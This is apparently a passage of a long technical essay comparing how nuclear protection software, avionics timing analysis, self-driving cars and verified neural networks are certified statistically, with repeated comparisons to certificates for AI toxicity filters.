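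The oracle therefore changed the answer by a factor of 46, in a test where the correct output was a single signal. The researchers' explanation for the late shutdowns is convincing because they measured the inaccuracies directly. The apparent failure in the first run is harder to dismiss. The researchers repeated that scenario 100 times without another failure and blamed the test setup, but 100 repeats can't rule out a fault that occurs 1 time in 50. Counting the apparent failure as real would double the estimate to 2 in 10,000.

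The researchers also acknowledge weaknesses in their model of demands. They assumed that the reactor was always at full power, and that a failing pump was about as likely to seize suddenly as to slow down gradually, although they expected gradual stops to be much more common. They say they chose some of the ranges for random values "without strong bases". They also left out accidents that required a response within 0.3 seconds, because the system was too slow to deal with them.

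An average over demands can hide a weak group here as well. Three causes (a stopped pump, a faulty valve and a blocked flow meter) accounted for about 86% of the expected events. Failed heaters in the pressure control equipment accounted for 0.4%, or about 40 of the 10,000 tests. Forty tests without a failure show only that the system fails on at most 7% of such events, at 95% confidence. But because people had defined the causes, a tester could easily run another 3,000 tests of heater failures.

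A wrong estimate would also have had limited consequences, because a separate protection system for the whole reactor always backed up the loop's own system. The researchers calculated that even a much higher failure probability for the loop's system would hardly affect the risk of core damage.

### The same conditions for a learned filter

*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) states that its positions "remain applicable" to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. The document, by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, sets out the common position of 11 regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, including Britain, China and South Korea. The American regulator attends the group's meetings but doesn't endorse the document for its own regulatory use.

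The common position requires evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff, and states that testing the finished code is not enough. The regulator and the operator must agree at the start of a project on what that evidence will be. ONR's 2023 guide supports its 1-in-10,000 limit by citing an earlier edition of the common position. The 2026 revision updated seven chapters, but not the one on software reliability.

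Kezins and colleagues designed their certificate for toxicity filters, but comparing it with the nuclear conditions helps show what it lacks.

| Condition | Reactor protection system | Cluster-based filter certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Model of real demands | Simulated faults, in proportion to their estimated frequency | Statements by GPT-3, balanced across 13 groups |
| Trusted oracle | A shutdown signal within a time limit | A label based on the prompt, which readers often disagreed with |
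| Finished software | The final release | One fixed set of weights and one threshold |
| Sound development | Written requirements and code that people can inspect | A trained network with no readable rules |
| Independent checking | A separate team, preferably with different methods | A calculation that others can repeat |
| Different backup | Simple hardware | None |

The filter largely meets the condition that the software be finished. A developer can freeze its weights as easily as a reactor program, and repeating the whole calculation after an update takes hours rather than months. The filter only partly meets the condition of independent checking. Others can repeat the calculation, but if they use the same records and bell curves, they will repeat any mistake in either. A team that collected its own harmful texts and counted how many the filter missed would provide a much better check.

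Sound development is harder to show. Under ONR's guide, developers should avoid programming tricks, limit how deeply they nest instructions, and let independent checkers analyse the source code. These rules are meant for logic that one person wrote and another can follow. A filter's developer can document the training data and the tests, but can't point to the part of the network that recognises a threat. The common position's general statement about AI doesn't specify what should replace this evidence for a learned system.

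A simple backup is also hard to find for text. A list of banned words is easy to check and fails for different reasons than a neural network does, but it would miss nearly all the veiled hostility in ToxiGen. Human reviewers are more capable, but they can't read ten million requests a day.

### Whether usage logs can replace physics

The largest difference is in the model of real demands. In the Idaho trial, all 200 failure combinations came from 44 basic events, such as a broken pump or a blocked strainer. The laws of heat and flow limited how the water could behave after any failure, and the protection functions received only 14 instrument signals. Nothing comparable limits what people can write. A user can put the same request in another language, a poem or a code, and no law of nature makes one version more likely than another.

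A defender of AI certificates could reply, with good reason, that operators don't need physics to learn what users write, because they can read their logs. Reactor engineers have to simulate demands because real ones are so rare, and the Idaho researchers guessed at some of their distributions. But a service with ten million requests a day has direct evidence of its ordinary traffic. Drawing test cases from that traffic would clearly improve on a dataset balanced across 13 groups.

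The difficulty is finding the harmful requests. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a tester who wants to show 90% coverage at 99% confidence needs 44 harmful requests with no misses, which means reviewing about 4.4 million random requests. To support ONR's figure of 1 in 10,000, the tester would need 46,000 harmful requests. The service would take 460 days to receive that many, and someone would have to find them among 4.6 billion requests.

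Reviewing only the requests that the filter flagged would save work, but would leave out every harmful request it missed. A better shortcut is to have a second, different detector pick out likely harmful requests, and then review a random sample of the requests that neither detector flagged. Even this takes a lot of work. If people reviewed a million of those remaining requests and found nothing harmful, there could still be up to about 30 unnoticed harmful requests a day, at 95% confidence, which is a lot for a service that receives an estimated 100 harmful requests a day.

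Logs also describe past use, which can change because what users write depends on the filter. The chance that a pump breaks doesn't depend on how good the protection software is, but someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and share the wording that worked. An operator can deal with gradual changes by drawing a fresh sample every month and testing again, so a certificate based on logs would need an expiry date.

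Regular sampling does not solve the problem of deliberate attacks, which may not appear in the logs until they begin. ONR leaves attackers out of the model of demands and sets separate security requirements in its guide. There it tells operators not to connect safety systems to other networks unless they can show that nobody could gain unauthorised access that way. A public chatbot has to accept text from anyone, so its operator can't keep attackers away from the filter's inputs.

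## Probabilistic limits on the running time of flight software

Flight software has to produce correct answers on time. A control program may run 100 times a second, and if one run takes too long, the aircraft may act on old data. Engineers proposed replacing the worst-case guarantee on running time with a probabilistic one. Wartel, Kosmidis and colleagues tried this on Airbus software in *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis* (2013).

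Older aircraft had a separate computer for each system. In newer designs, several programs share a computer, and a fixed schedule gives each program its own time slots. To set the length of a slot, designers need the program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take for any valid input and any starting state of the hardware.

### Why static bounds come out loose

Static analysis derives a limit on running time without running the program. *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) describes three steps. The analyst works out which paths through the code are possible and how often each loop can repeat, uses a model of the processor to find an upper limit on the time each stretch of code can take, and then calculates the time for the slowest possible path. If the model is right and no approximation underestimates the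 time, no run can exceed the limit.

Modern processors make the second step difficult because they keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. In the processor that Wartel and colleagues simulated, a fetch takes 1 cycle if the data is in the cache and 100 cycles if it isn't. What the cache contains depends on what the program did earlier, which may depend on its inputs. An analyst who can't tell whether the data will be in the cache has to assume the slow case. Suppose a program makes 1,000 reads, and the data is always in the cache for 950 of them and never for the other 50. The reads take 5,950 cycles, but an analyst who can't show that any of them will be fast must allow 100,000, about 17 times as long. A tighter limit requires detailed information about the processor, which is expensive to obtain and check.

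A loose limit is safe, but it leaves the computer idle for much of each slot. Many companies therefore take the longest time measured over many runs of the program and add a margin, often 20%. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean point out that nothing guarantees the true worst case lies within that margin.

### From a few hundred runs to one in 10¹⁵

Measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis keeps the measurements but replaces the margin with a statistical calculation. It gives a time limit and an exceedance probability, which is the chance that a run takes longer than the limit. Wartel and colleagues derived the required probability from aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A program that runs 100 times a second runs 360,000 times an hour, so the probability that a run exceeds its limit can be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. They rounded this down to 10⁻¹⁵.

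Confirming that figure by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 950,000 years. Wartel and colleagues used a few hundred runs, in five steps:

1. They ran the program 100 times on a processor with a randomised cache, which picks at random where to store data and what to discard. Two statistical tests checked whether the times behaved like independent draws from a single distribution.
2. They divided the times into groups of 50 and kept the longest time in each group.
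3. They fitted an extreme-value distribution to these longest times.
4. They added 50 more runs and repeated the process until the fitted curve hardly changed.
5. They read off the time that the curve exceeds with the chosen probability.

The third step relies on a theorem about maxima. If the longest times in large groups of independent draws settle into a stable pattern, the pattern must belong to one of three families of curves. Wartel and colleagues used the Gumbel family, which suits distributions whose tails shrink roughly exponentially:

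> probability that the longest time in a group exceeds x = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ))

Here μ sets the position of the curve and σ its spread. (A single run is about 50 times less likely to exceed x than the longest of 50 runs.) Far out in the tail, the probability is close to e^(−(x − μ)/σ), so each tenfold reduction in the probability adds 2.3σ to the time limit. The limit therefore grows slowly as the probability shrinks. In the Airbus study, making the probability a thousand times smaller raised the limits by less than 0.9%.

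### The Airbus trial

The program in the study collects data for the flight control computers and helps with their maintenance. Static analysis of the real computer would have taken too much work and given too loose a limit, partly because operating system code was mixed in with the program. The real processor also had no randomised cache, so Wartel and colleagues ran the program on a simulator. For comparison, they also simulated an ordinary cache and used the longest running time they observed. The probabilistic limits below are for an exceedance probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

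| Part of the program | Runs | Longest time with ordinary cache (cycles) | Longest time plus 20% | Probabilistic limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | 600 | 2,731,095 | 3,277,314 | 2,735,109 |
| Unpacking data | 250 | 1,289,408 | 1,547,290 | 1,294,519 |
| Processing data | 300 | 1,416,794 | 1,700,153 | 1,470,490 |
| Switching programs | 250 | 1,107,376 | 1,328,851 | 1,124,934 |

The probabilistic limits are 0.1% to 3.8% above the longest measured times and 14% to 17% below the limits with the usual margin. Wartel and colleagues report the reduction from the usual limits as 16% to 20% of the longest measured time. The analysis took less than five minutes for each part, and the randomised cache slowed the program by less than 1% on average.

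A second Airbus study, *Timing analysis of an avionics case study on complex hardware/software platforms*, followed in 2015. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean report that its limits for two programs on a multicore processor were 15% and 28% above the longest ordinary times. The 28% margin is larger than the usual 20%.

A lower limit is an improvement only if it is valid, and neither comparison can establish that. The 20% margin is itself a judgement, and Wartel and colleagues had no static limit to compare with. The curves are also fitted to very few data points. If the groups of 50 don't overlap, 250 runs provide only five longest times. Even if none of the 250 runs exceeds the limit, they show only, at 95% confidence, that the probability of a run exceeding it is at most 1.2%. The claimed probability is 14 factors of ten lower, and that difference comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

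The limit depends heavily on that shape. A curve from the same theory with a slightly heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.1, where Gumbel has 0) is 27% farther from μ than Gumbel at a probability of 1 in 100, and about nine times as far at 10⁻¹⁵. Wartel and colleagues tested whether the Gumbel shape fitted, and all four parts passed, but a few hundred runs are seldom enough to distinguish two such curves. In *Open Challenges for Probabilistic Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time*, Jiménez Gil, Bate and colleagues (2017) warn that uncertainty grows with the distance between the measurements and the limit, and that the curve's exceedance probability usually differs from the actual rate of overruns.

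### Slow runs that testing never reaches

A good fit to the measured times doesn't help if the slowest runs have a different cause. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean imagine a program with ten inputs, each a whole number from 1 to 6. It normally takes between 10 and 60 units of time, but one combination of inputs causes a conflict in the hardware, and the run takes 600. There are about 60 million combinations, so 1,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it. The fitted curve would describe the variation between 10 and 60 and give a limit far below 600. If the program ran 100 times a second on random inputs in use, the slow run would occur about once a week.

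Real inputs make this worse, because the slowest code often handles emergencies. Jiménez Gil and colleagues give the example of a car's steering system responding to a burst tyre. Engineers can't safely reproduce many such events on the road, and simulations of them are not entirely realistic. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean also describe an experiment with artificial programs whose true distribution of running times was known. When the tests covered every path, the method gave valid limits at a probability of 10⁻⁹. As the experimenters left out more paths, more of the limits were too low.

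### Randomness or ignorance

Suppose an engineer obtains a running-time limit with an exceedance probability of 10⁻¹⁵. *On the Meaning of pWCET Distributions and their use in Schedulability Analysis* (Davis, Burns and Griffin, 2017) uses two imaginary systems to show that this probability can mean two different things. Both systems take ten inputs, each from 1 to 6.

System A adds up its inputs. If the total is odd, it takes 40 cycles. If the total is even, it runs ten instructions, each taking a random 1 to 6 cycles, like a roll of a die. System B has no randomness. It looks up its running time in a huge fixed table with one entry for every combination of inputs. Half the entries are 40, and the others are totals of ten dice rolls, in an order nobody knows. When measured with random inputs, the two systems look much the same.

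Systems A and B behave differently after an overrun. Suppose the limit is 59 cycles. System A exceeds it only when all ten of its instructions take 6 cycles, and one overrun doesn't make another more likely on the next run. If System B's table has an entry of 60, the system exceeds the limit every time it receives that combination of inputs, so it would overrun on every run while the inputs stayed the same. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean note that many control systems can tolerate a few missed deadlines in a row but not a long blackout, so System B's repeated overruns are much more dangerous.

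For System B, the 10⁻¹⁵ measures the engineer's ignorance. Davis and colleagues interpret it as a claim that, of all the similar systems that could have produced the same measurements, one in 10¹⁵ has a worst case above the limit. A single overrun reduces confidence in the limit to zero, whereas for System A it could just be bad luck. But nobody can say which systems count as similar, so the reference class problem applies here too. Two years later, Davis and Cucu-Grosjean called this kind of interpretation confusing and preferred to treat the probability as the long-run share of runs that exceed the limit. Their interpretation doesn't depend on hypothetical systems, but it makes the figure right only if the test runs represent the runs in flight.

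### Building the assumptions into the hardware

Proponents have a good reply to part of this. They change the processor so that its timing really is random, instead of hoping that running times behave like random draws. Davis and colleagues describe this as trading ignorance for randomness. According to *Heart of Gold*, a 2014 paper by Abella, Quiñones and colleagues with an Airbus co-author, engineers must either make each component whose timing varies take at least as long in testing as it ever will in flight, or randomise its timing in the same way in both. A division circuit that is slower for some numbers can be made to always take its longest time. Assuming the slowest case for every cache access would be far too pessimistic, so a random number generator controls the cache.

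Abella and colleagues calculate how much testing this takes. If a delay has a 10% chance of occurring in each run, the chance of never seeing it in 500 runs is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. If a program has 1,000 such delays, the chance of missing at least one is still only about 10⁻²⁰, far below the target of 10⁻¹⁵. The tests don't need to produce all the delays in the same run, because the fitted curve estimates how often they will coincide. But if each delay has only a 1% chance per run, 500 runs will almost certainly miss at least one of the 1,000. Abella and colleagues argue that missing some delays does no harm if they are all about equally long, as with cache misses. They accept that the curve can't account for random events whose effects never appear in the data.

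Randomised caches turned out to produce such events. At the start of each run, the cache in the Airbus study picks a new random layout for the program's data. In a few layouts, pieces of constantly used data keep pushing each other out of the cache, and the run becomes very slow. If the chance of such a layout is one in a million, 600 test runs have a 0.06% chance of including one. In flight, at 100 runs a second, such a layout would occur about every three hours.

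Abella and colleagues proposed testing with a smaller cache so that bad layouts would occur more often, but later researchers found this worked only for simple kinds of program. One refinement raised the number of runs needed from 3,000 to 500,000 in some cases. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, whose survey covers work up to August 2018, found no practical solution that guaranteed trustworthy results for realistic programs. They call the results of both Airbus studies "questionable" because the researchers don't appear to have checked for bad layouts. They also conclude that randomised hardware is neither necessary nor sufficient for the method to work.

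The principle still seems sound to me for dealing with hardware, because a random number generator is far easier to study than the full history of a cache. But it doesn't randomise the program's inputs. For the data-processing part of the Airbus program, Wartel and colleagues relied on industrial experts to judge that the tests had covered enough paths.

### What certification authorities accept

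By 2026, the method had not become an established route to certification. Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, advises customers that no statistical method is well established for this purpose and that they should agree on their approach with the certification authority.

The main recent guidance concerns processors with several cores, where programs slow each other down by competing for memory. Under EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), developers who can't show they have dealt with this interference should determine the worst-case time by analysis and confirm it by tests on the real processor, with all the programs running. The guidance doesn't set an acceptable probability of exceeding that time. It allows other methods if they are equally safe and EASA approves them, so a developer could propose a probabilistic argument. The American version, the FAA's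 *AC 20-193* (2024), is substantially identical, according to Green Hills Software, which supplies software for such processors.

Randomised hardware is also hard to reconcile with what authorities ask for. EASA's definition of determinism includes repeatably producing a result within a specific period. The US Air Force's *Multicore Processor Environments Supporting Safety Critical Functions* (2022) includes draft standards under which developers disable processor features that could make processing non-deterministic. A randomised cache doesn't change a program's outputs, but it is designed to make the timing vary.

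Commercial interest has continued. Electronica Azi's *Vector Expands Timing Analysis Expertise Through RocqStat Acquisition* reports that Vector, a large supplier of tools for car software, bought a timing tool from StatInf, a spin-off of the French research institute Inria. Liliana Cucu-Grosjean, who was at both StatInf and Inria in 2024, had by then become more cautious about the word "probabilistic", and in *Statistical, Stochastic or Probabilistic (Worst-Case Execution) Execution Time?* (2024) proposes calling limits based on measurements "statistical" instead. The paper describes the use of these limits in scheduling programs on several cores as an open problem.

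### Fitted tails for harmful text

The probability in the mixture certificate for toxicity filters also comes from a fitted curve, but it depends much less on extrapolation. A 99.5% certificate corresponds to a miss rate of 1 in 200, and Kezins and colleagues had 10,000 harmful records, enough to check that rate by counting. Timing engineers who need a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ can't check it that way.

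The filter certificate has much less support for its assumptions about where the data come from. Timing engineers test whether their measurements look like independent draws, and the randomised cache gives them a physical reason to expect independence. No such mechanism randomises the harmful text a filter receives. ToxiGen's designers chose the proportions in the dataset, and in actual use people choose what to write.

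An operator could introduce some of the randomness deliberately by using a random number generator to pick which requests go to human reviewers. Randomised smoothing applies the same principle to small changes in a picture. But neither technique controls what users will write in the future.

A filter with fixed weights also resembles System B, because it gives the same text the same score every time. Anyone who finds a harmful request that gets through can reuse it until the operator changes the filter.

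## Self-driving cars and risk summed over kinds of situation

Self-driving cars are a better testing ground than content filters for statistics over groups of inputs. Few road users try to make a car crash, and a crash is much easier to recognise than a harmful text.

Developers rely on statistics because nobody can give a worst-case guarantee for a self-driving car. The guarantee would have to cover every scene the car's cameras might record, and nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain a pedestrian. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes the road as an "open context", which produces many scenarios that the car perceives and understands imperfectly. A verifier can sometimes prove that a network's answer stays the same under any tiny change to one picture. But Dong, Huang and colleagues point out in *Reliability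 Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) that a network is perfectly robust in the worst case only if this holds for every input, which developers will very rarely achieve.

### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken. A camera in perfect working order, for example, may fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Some invented examples:

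| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car ahead brakes gently in daylight | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| **Unknown** | A parade float that nobody planned for, which the car avoids anyway | A mirrored trailer that the car mistakes for open road |

The aim is to make the group of unknown, hazardous scenarios as small as possible. For known hazards, the remaining risk is acceptable if their probability meets the developer's targets. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) concludes that developers therefore need to know how often each hazard occurs. They also need to know which conditions occur together. A car that spends 10% of its time in commuter traffic and 2% facing a low sun would face both 0.2% of the time if the two were unrelated. But commuters drive at sunrise and sunset, so the true figure could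 be as high as 2%.

Developers must show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown hazards is acceptable. The standard suggests 16 methods of evaluating this risk but gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are.

### Adding up risk cell by cell

Dong and colleagues propose a way to calculate the failure probability of a network that classifies images. They divide all possible inputs into small regions called cells. For each cell, they estimate how often an input falls there and how often the network gets it wrong, and then they add up the products:

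> failure probability = Σ (share of inputs in cell i) × (failure rate in cell i)

The mixture certificate for toxicity filters is a sum of the same kind, with learned clusters in place of cells. An invented example with three cells shows how a rare one can dominate the total:

| Cell | Share of situations | Failure rate in the cell | Failures per million situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road in daylight | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.95 |
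| Night or rain | 4.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |
| Overturned lorry across the road | 0.01% | 1 in 10 | 10 |

The overturned lorry accounts for 87% of the roughly 11 failures per million. Eliminating every failure on dry roads in daylight would reduce the total by only 8%. A developer who recorded 10,000 random situations would have a 37% chance of seeing no overturned lorry, in which case the calculation would give about 1.4 failures per million, roughly an eighth of the true figure.

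The failure rate in a rare cell is easier to measure than its frequency, because developers can simulate the situation or stage it on a test track. With random driving, they would need about 30 million situations to encounter 3,000 overturned lorries. This is the appeal of scenario-based testing, which much of the car industry prefers to driving enormous distances. However, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that passing every scenario on a list doesn't establish a car's crash probability, because the list doesn't include how often each scenario occurs. Finding more bugs doesn't necessarily make a car much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

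### A network that marks its own work

The cells must be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that pictures with different correct labels in real image collections differ by at least some minimum amount. In their first example, the inputs are points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. They estimate each cell's share of inputs by fitting a smooth surface to the known points, and its failure rate by running the network on random points inside it.

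Some cells contain no known points, so nobody has supplied a correct label for them. In these cells, the method takes the network's most common answer as correct. Dong and colleagues tried the method on three artificial datasets:

| Dataset | Error rate on ordinary test data | Failure probability from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

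If the test points follow the input distribution, both columns estimate the same thing, yet the cell-based figure for the sparse data is about a tenth of the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the networks' robustness to small changes. A likelier explanation is that the method labels empty cells by a vote of the network's own answers. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method counts the wrong answer as correct and records no failures. The gap is widest for the sparse data, which fits this explanation, although small test sets could also contribute.

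The confidence bounds look too tight as well. The paper lists a variance of 0.000004 for the first example, which gives a 97.5% upper bound of about 0.88% under its formula. The published bound is 0.49%, which matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Photographs are harder to handle because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in a picture, and a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each picture to a few numbers, estimate frequencies in the compressed space, and test a random sample of the cells that surround recorded pictures. A situation that nobody recorded has no such cell, so it adds nothing to the estimated risk.

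Their main case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines. Its network has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the robot's docking cage. A wrong label does no damage by itself, so the researchers traced how one could lead the robot to plan a bad path and come too close to the equipment. They then estimated the failure probability of two versions of the network, and the version trained on deliberately altered pictures (adversarial training) had the lower estimate.

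A second study used a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the network's average precision on ordinary pictures from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. A test of robustness alone would have favoured adversarial training.

The method depends on seven assumptions, including that the data occur at the same frequencies as in real use, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that errors in the estimates for different cells are unrelated. Dong and colleagues admit that the assumption of unrelated errors is hard to justify, but they doubt that any equally rigorous method could work with weaker assumptions. They expect self-driving cars to be an easier case because companies have recorded millions of miles of driving.

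### How complete is a list of traffic situations?

With enough recordings, developers can ask whether any kinds of situation are still missing. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a network on 9,841 three-second clips, each showing the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. The network sorted the clips into learned clusters, whose maximum number the researchers set at 64, 128 or 256. (It used only 253 of the 256.)

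They then imagined one additional type of situation with a chosen frequency. By simulation, they estimated how many random clips a collector would need for a 95% chance of seeing every known type and the new one at least once:

| Clusters | New type: 1 in 1,000 clips | New type: 1 in 10,000 | New type: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
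| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of these numbers are close to three divided by the frequency of the rarest type, as in the zero-failure bound. A single-clip cluster among the 128 would explain the jump from 3,853 to 29,986 in the first column. Such a cluster would have a frequency of 1 in 9,841, so a collector would need about 29,500 clips to be 95% sure of seeing it again.

The same 9,841 clips are therefore complete by this standard with 64 clusters and badly incomplete with 128. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the number of clusters. Using fewer clusters makes completeness easier to reach but groups dissimilar situations together.

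The clusters' frequencies also don't match those of real traffic, because the researchers balanced the clips so that about a third showed a car staying in its lane, a third moving left and a third moving right. The network can never detect a new type of situation, because it assigns every clip to the nearest existing cluster. And since the data contain only positions and speeds, a mattress on the road is invisible unless the vehicles swerve around it.

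People can define the types of situation themselves instead of using learned clusters. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes each driving situation by features that are either present or absent. Three independent features give eight possible classes, so a set of test drives that contains only one class has 12.5% coverage. Unlike with learned clusters, the tester can list the seven missing classes and look for them. But the number of classes doubles with every feature, and the list leaves out any feature nobody thought of.

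### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians can estimate how often new types will turn up without knowing what they are. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and it also bears the name of Alan Turing. Take one clip out of a collection and check whether the remaining clips include its type. They don't if that clip was the only example. If f₁ types each have exactly one example among n clips, then:

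> chance that the next clip is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a developer has 10,000 clips, and 20 types of situation appear in only one clip each. The chance that the next clip shows a new type is then about 0.2%. The number of missing types is still unknown, because 20 missing types that each occur once in 10,000 clips would add up to the same 0.2% as 2,000 that each occur once in a million.

The estimate supplies the term missing from the cell-by-cell sum. If the car failed in every new type of situation, a 0.2% chance of meeting one would add 2,000 failures per million situations, far more than the 11 in the three-cell example. So to claim a low failure probability, the developer needs a separate reason to believe that the car can handle most new types of situation, perhaps because it slows down when it doesn't recognise something.

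The estimate can also be quite imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is about 0.61/n for the least favourable distribution. With 10,000 clips, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, four times the estimate in the example. The error is usually much smaller when few types have only one example.

The method assumes independent samples, but real data are rarely independent. *Forking* (2026) tested the method on ordinary text by measuring how often familiar word sequences continued in ways that the training text didn't contain. The estimates were 6% to 14% too low. The error could be larger for driving data, because a single snowstorm might produce 500 clips of the same type. That type would then look common even though the car had encountered it on only one occasion. Counting storms instead of clips would help.

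Seeing a type of situation once or twice is not enough to establish how well the car handles it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 59, for instance, it would estimate the share of use in situations with too few examples to support a claim of even a 95% success rate.

An operator of a content filter could use the same method. If reviewers found 3,000 harmful requests in a month, and 150 were each the only example of its type, about 5% of future harmful requests would be of new types. At 100 harmful requests a day, that is about five. The mixture certificate for toxicity filters has no term for these requests. The estimate would be too low if attackers were inventing new types.

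### 275 million miles

Mileage avoids the need for cells or clusters, because a car on public roads meets situations at their real frequencies. In *Driving to Safety*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to match human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, showing a rate no higher than that with 95% confidence takes

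> 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven about that far, covering 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with no human driver, and it was adding millions more each week. The company compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

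| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even for the most serious crashes, of which there were three, a 95% interval for the expected number extends only to about nine, far below 58. Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

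Other comparisons support the result. Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles in 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports its figure of 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent analysis of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group. Its researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

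One objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag deployments have fallen just as much as injuries, so empty cars probably explain little of the reduction in injuries.

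The record is therefore strong evidence that, on surface streets in these areas, Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than average human drivers would have, including fewer serious injuries. The evidence is inconclusive for some kinds of crash. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had about 13, too small a difference to rule out chance. The comparison also excludes motorways, and none of the areas gets much snow.

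Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even if Waymo had none, we could only just be 95% confident that its rate is lower. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

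Scenario testing can fill part of this gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. However, the original crashes all involved human drivers, so reconstructing them can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

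The mileage also comes from many versions of the software. Britain's nuclear regulator wouldn't accept such a record as a test of the latest version. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before it releases each version, and later uses the crash record to check that process.

### What American regulators require

California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report crashes since 2014. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration introduced a similar federal requirement in 2021. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), companies don't have to report how many miles they drive or whether a human was driving. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not. In the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, the institute's researchers identified 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that a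 person would probably have reported to the police. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company without the mileage.

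## Worst-case proofs for neural networks

Researchers have proved worst-case guarantees for several neural networks whose inputs are simple enough to define exactly. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. By contrast, nobody can define in pixels which pictures contain a pedestrian.

An experimental version of ACAS Xu uses 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It then advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a tool for checking such networks against properties that people write in advance. One property is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex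 proved some of the properties and found a counterexample to another, an encounter in which a network gave advice that the property ruled out.

An engineer can picture that encounter because it consists of a distance, two angles and two speeds, but can't turn the failing corner of a box around harmful texts back into a sentence.

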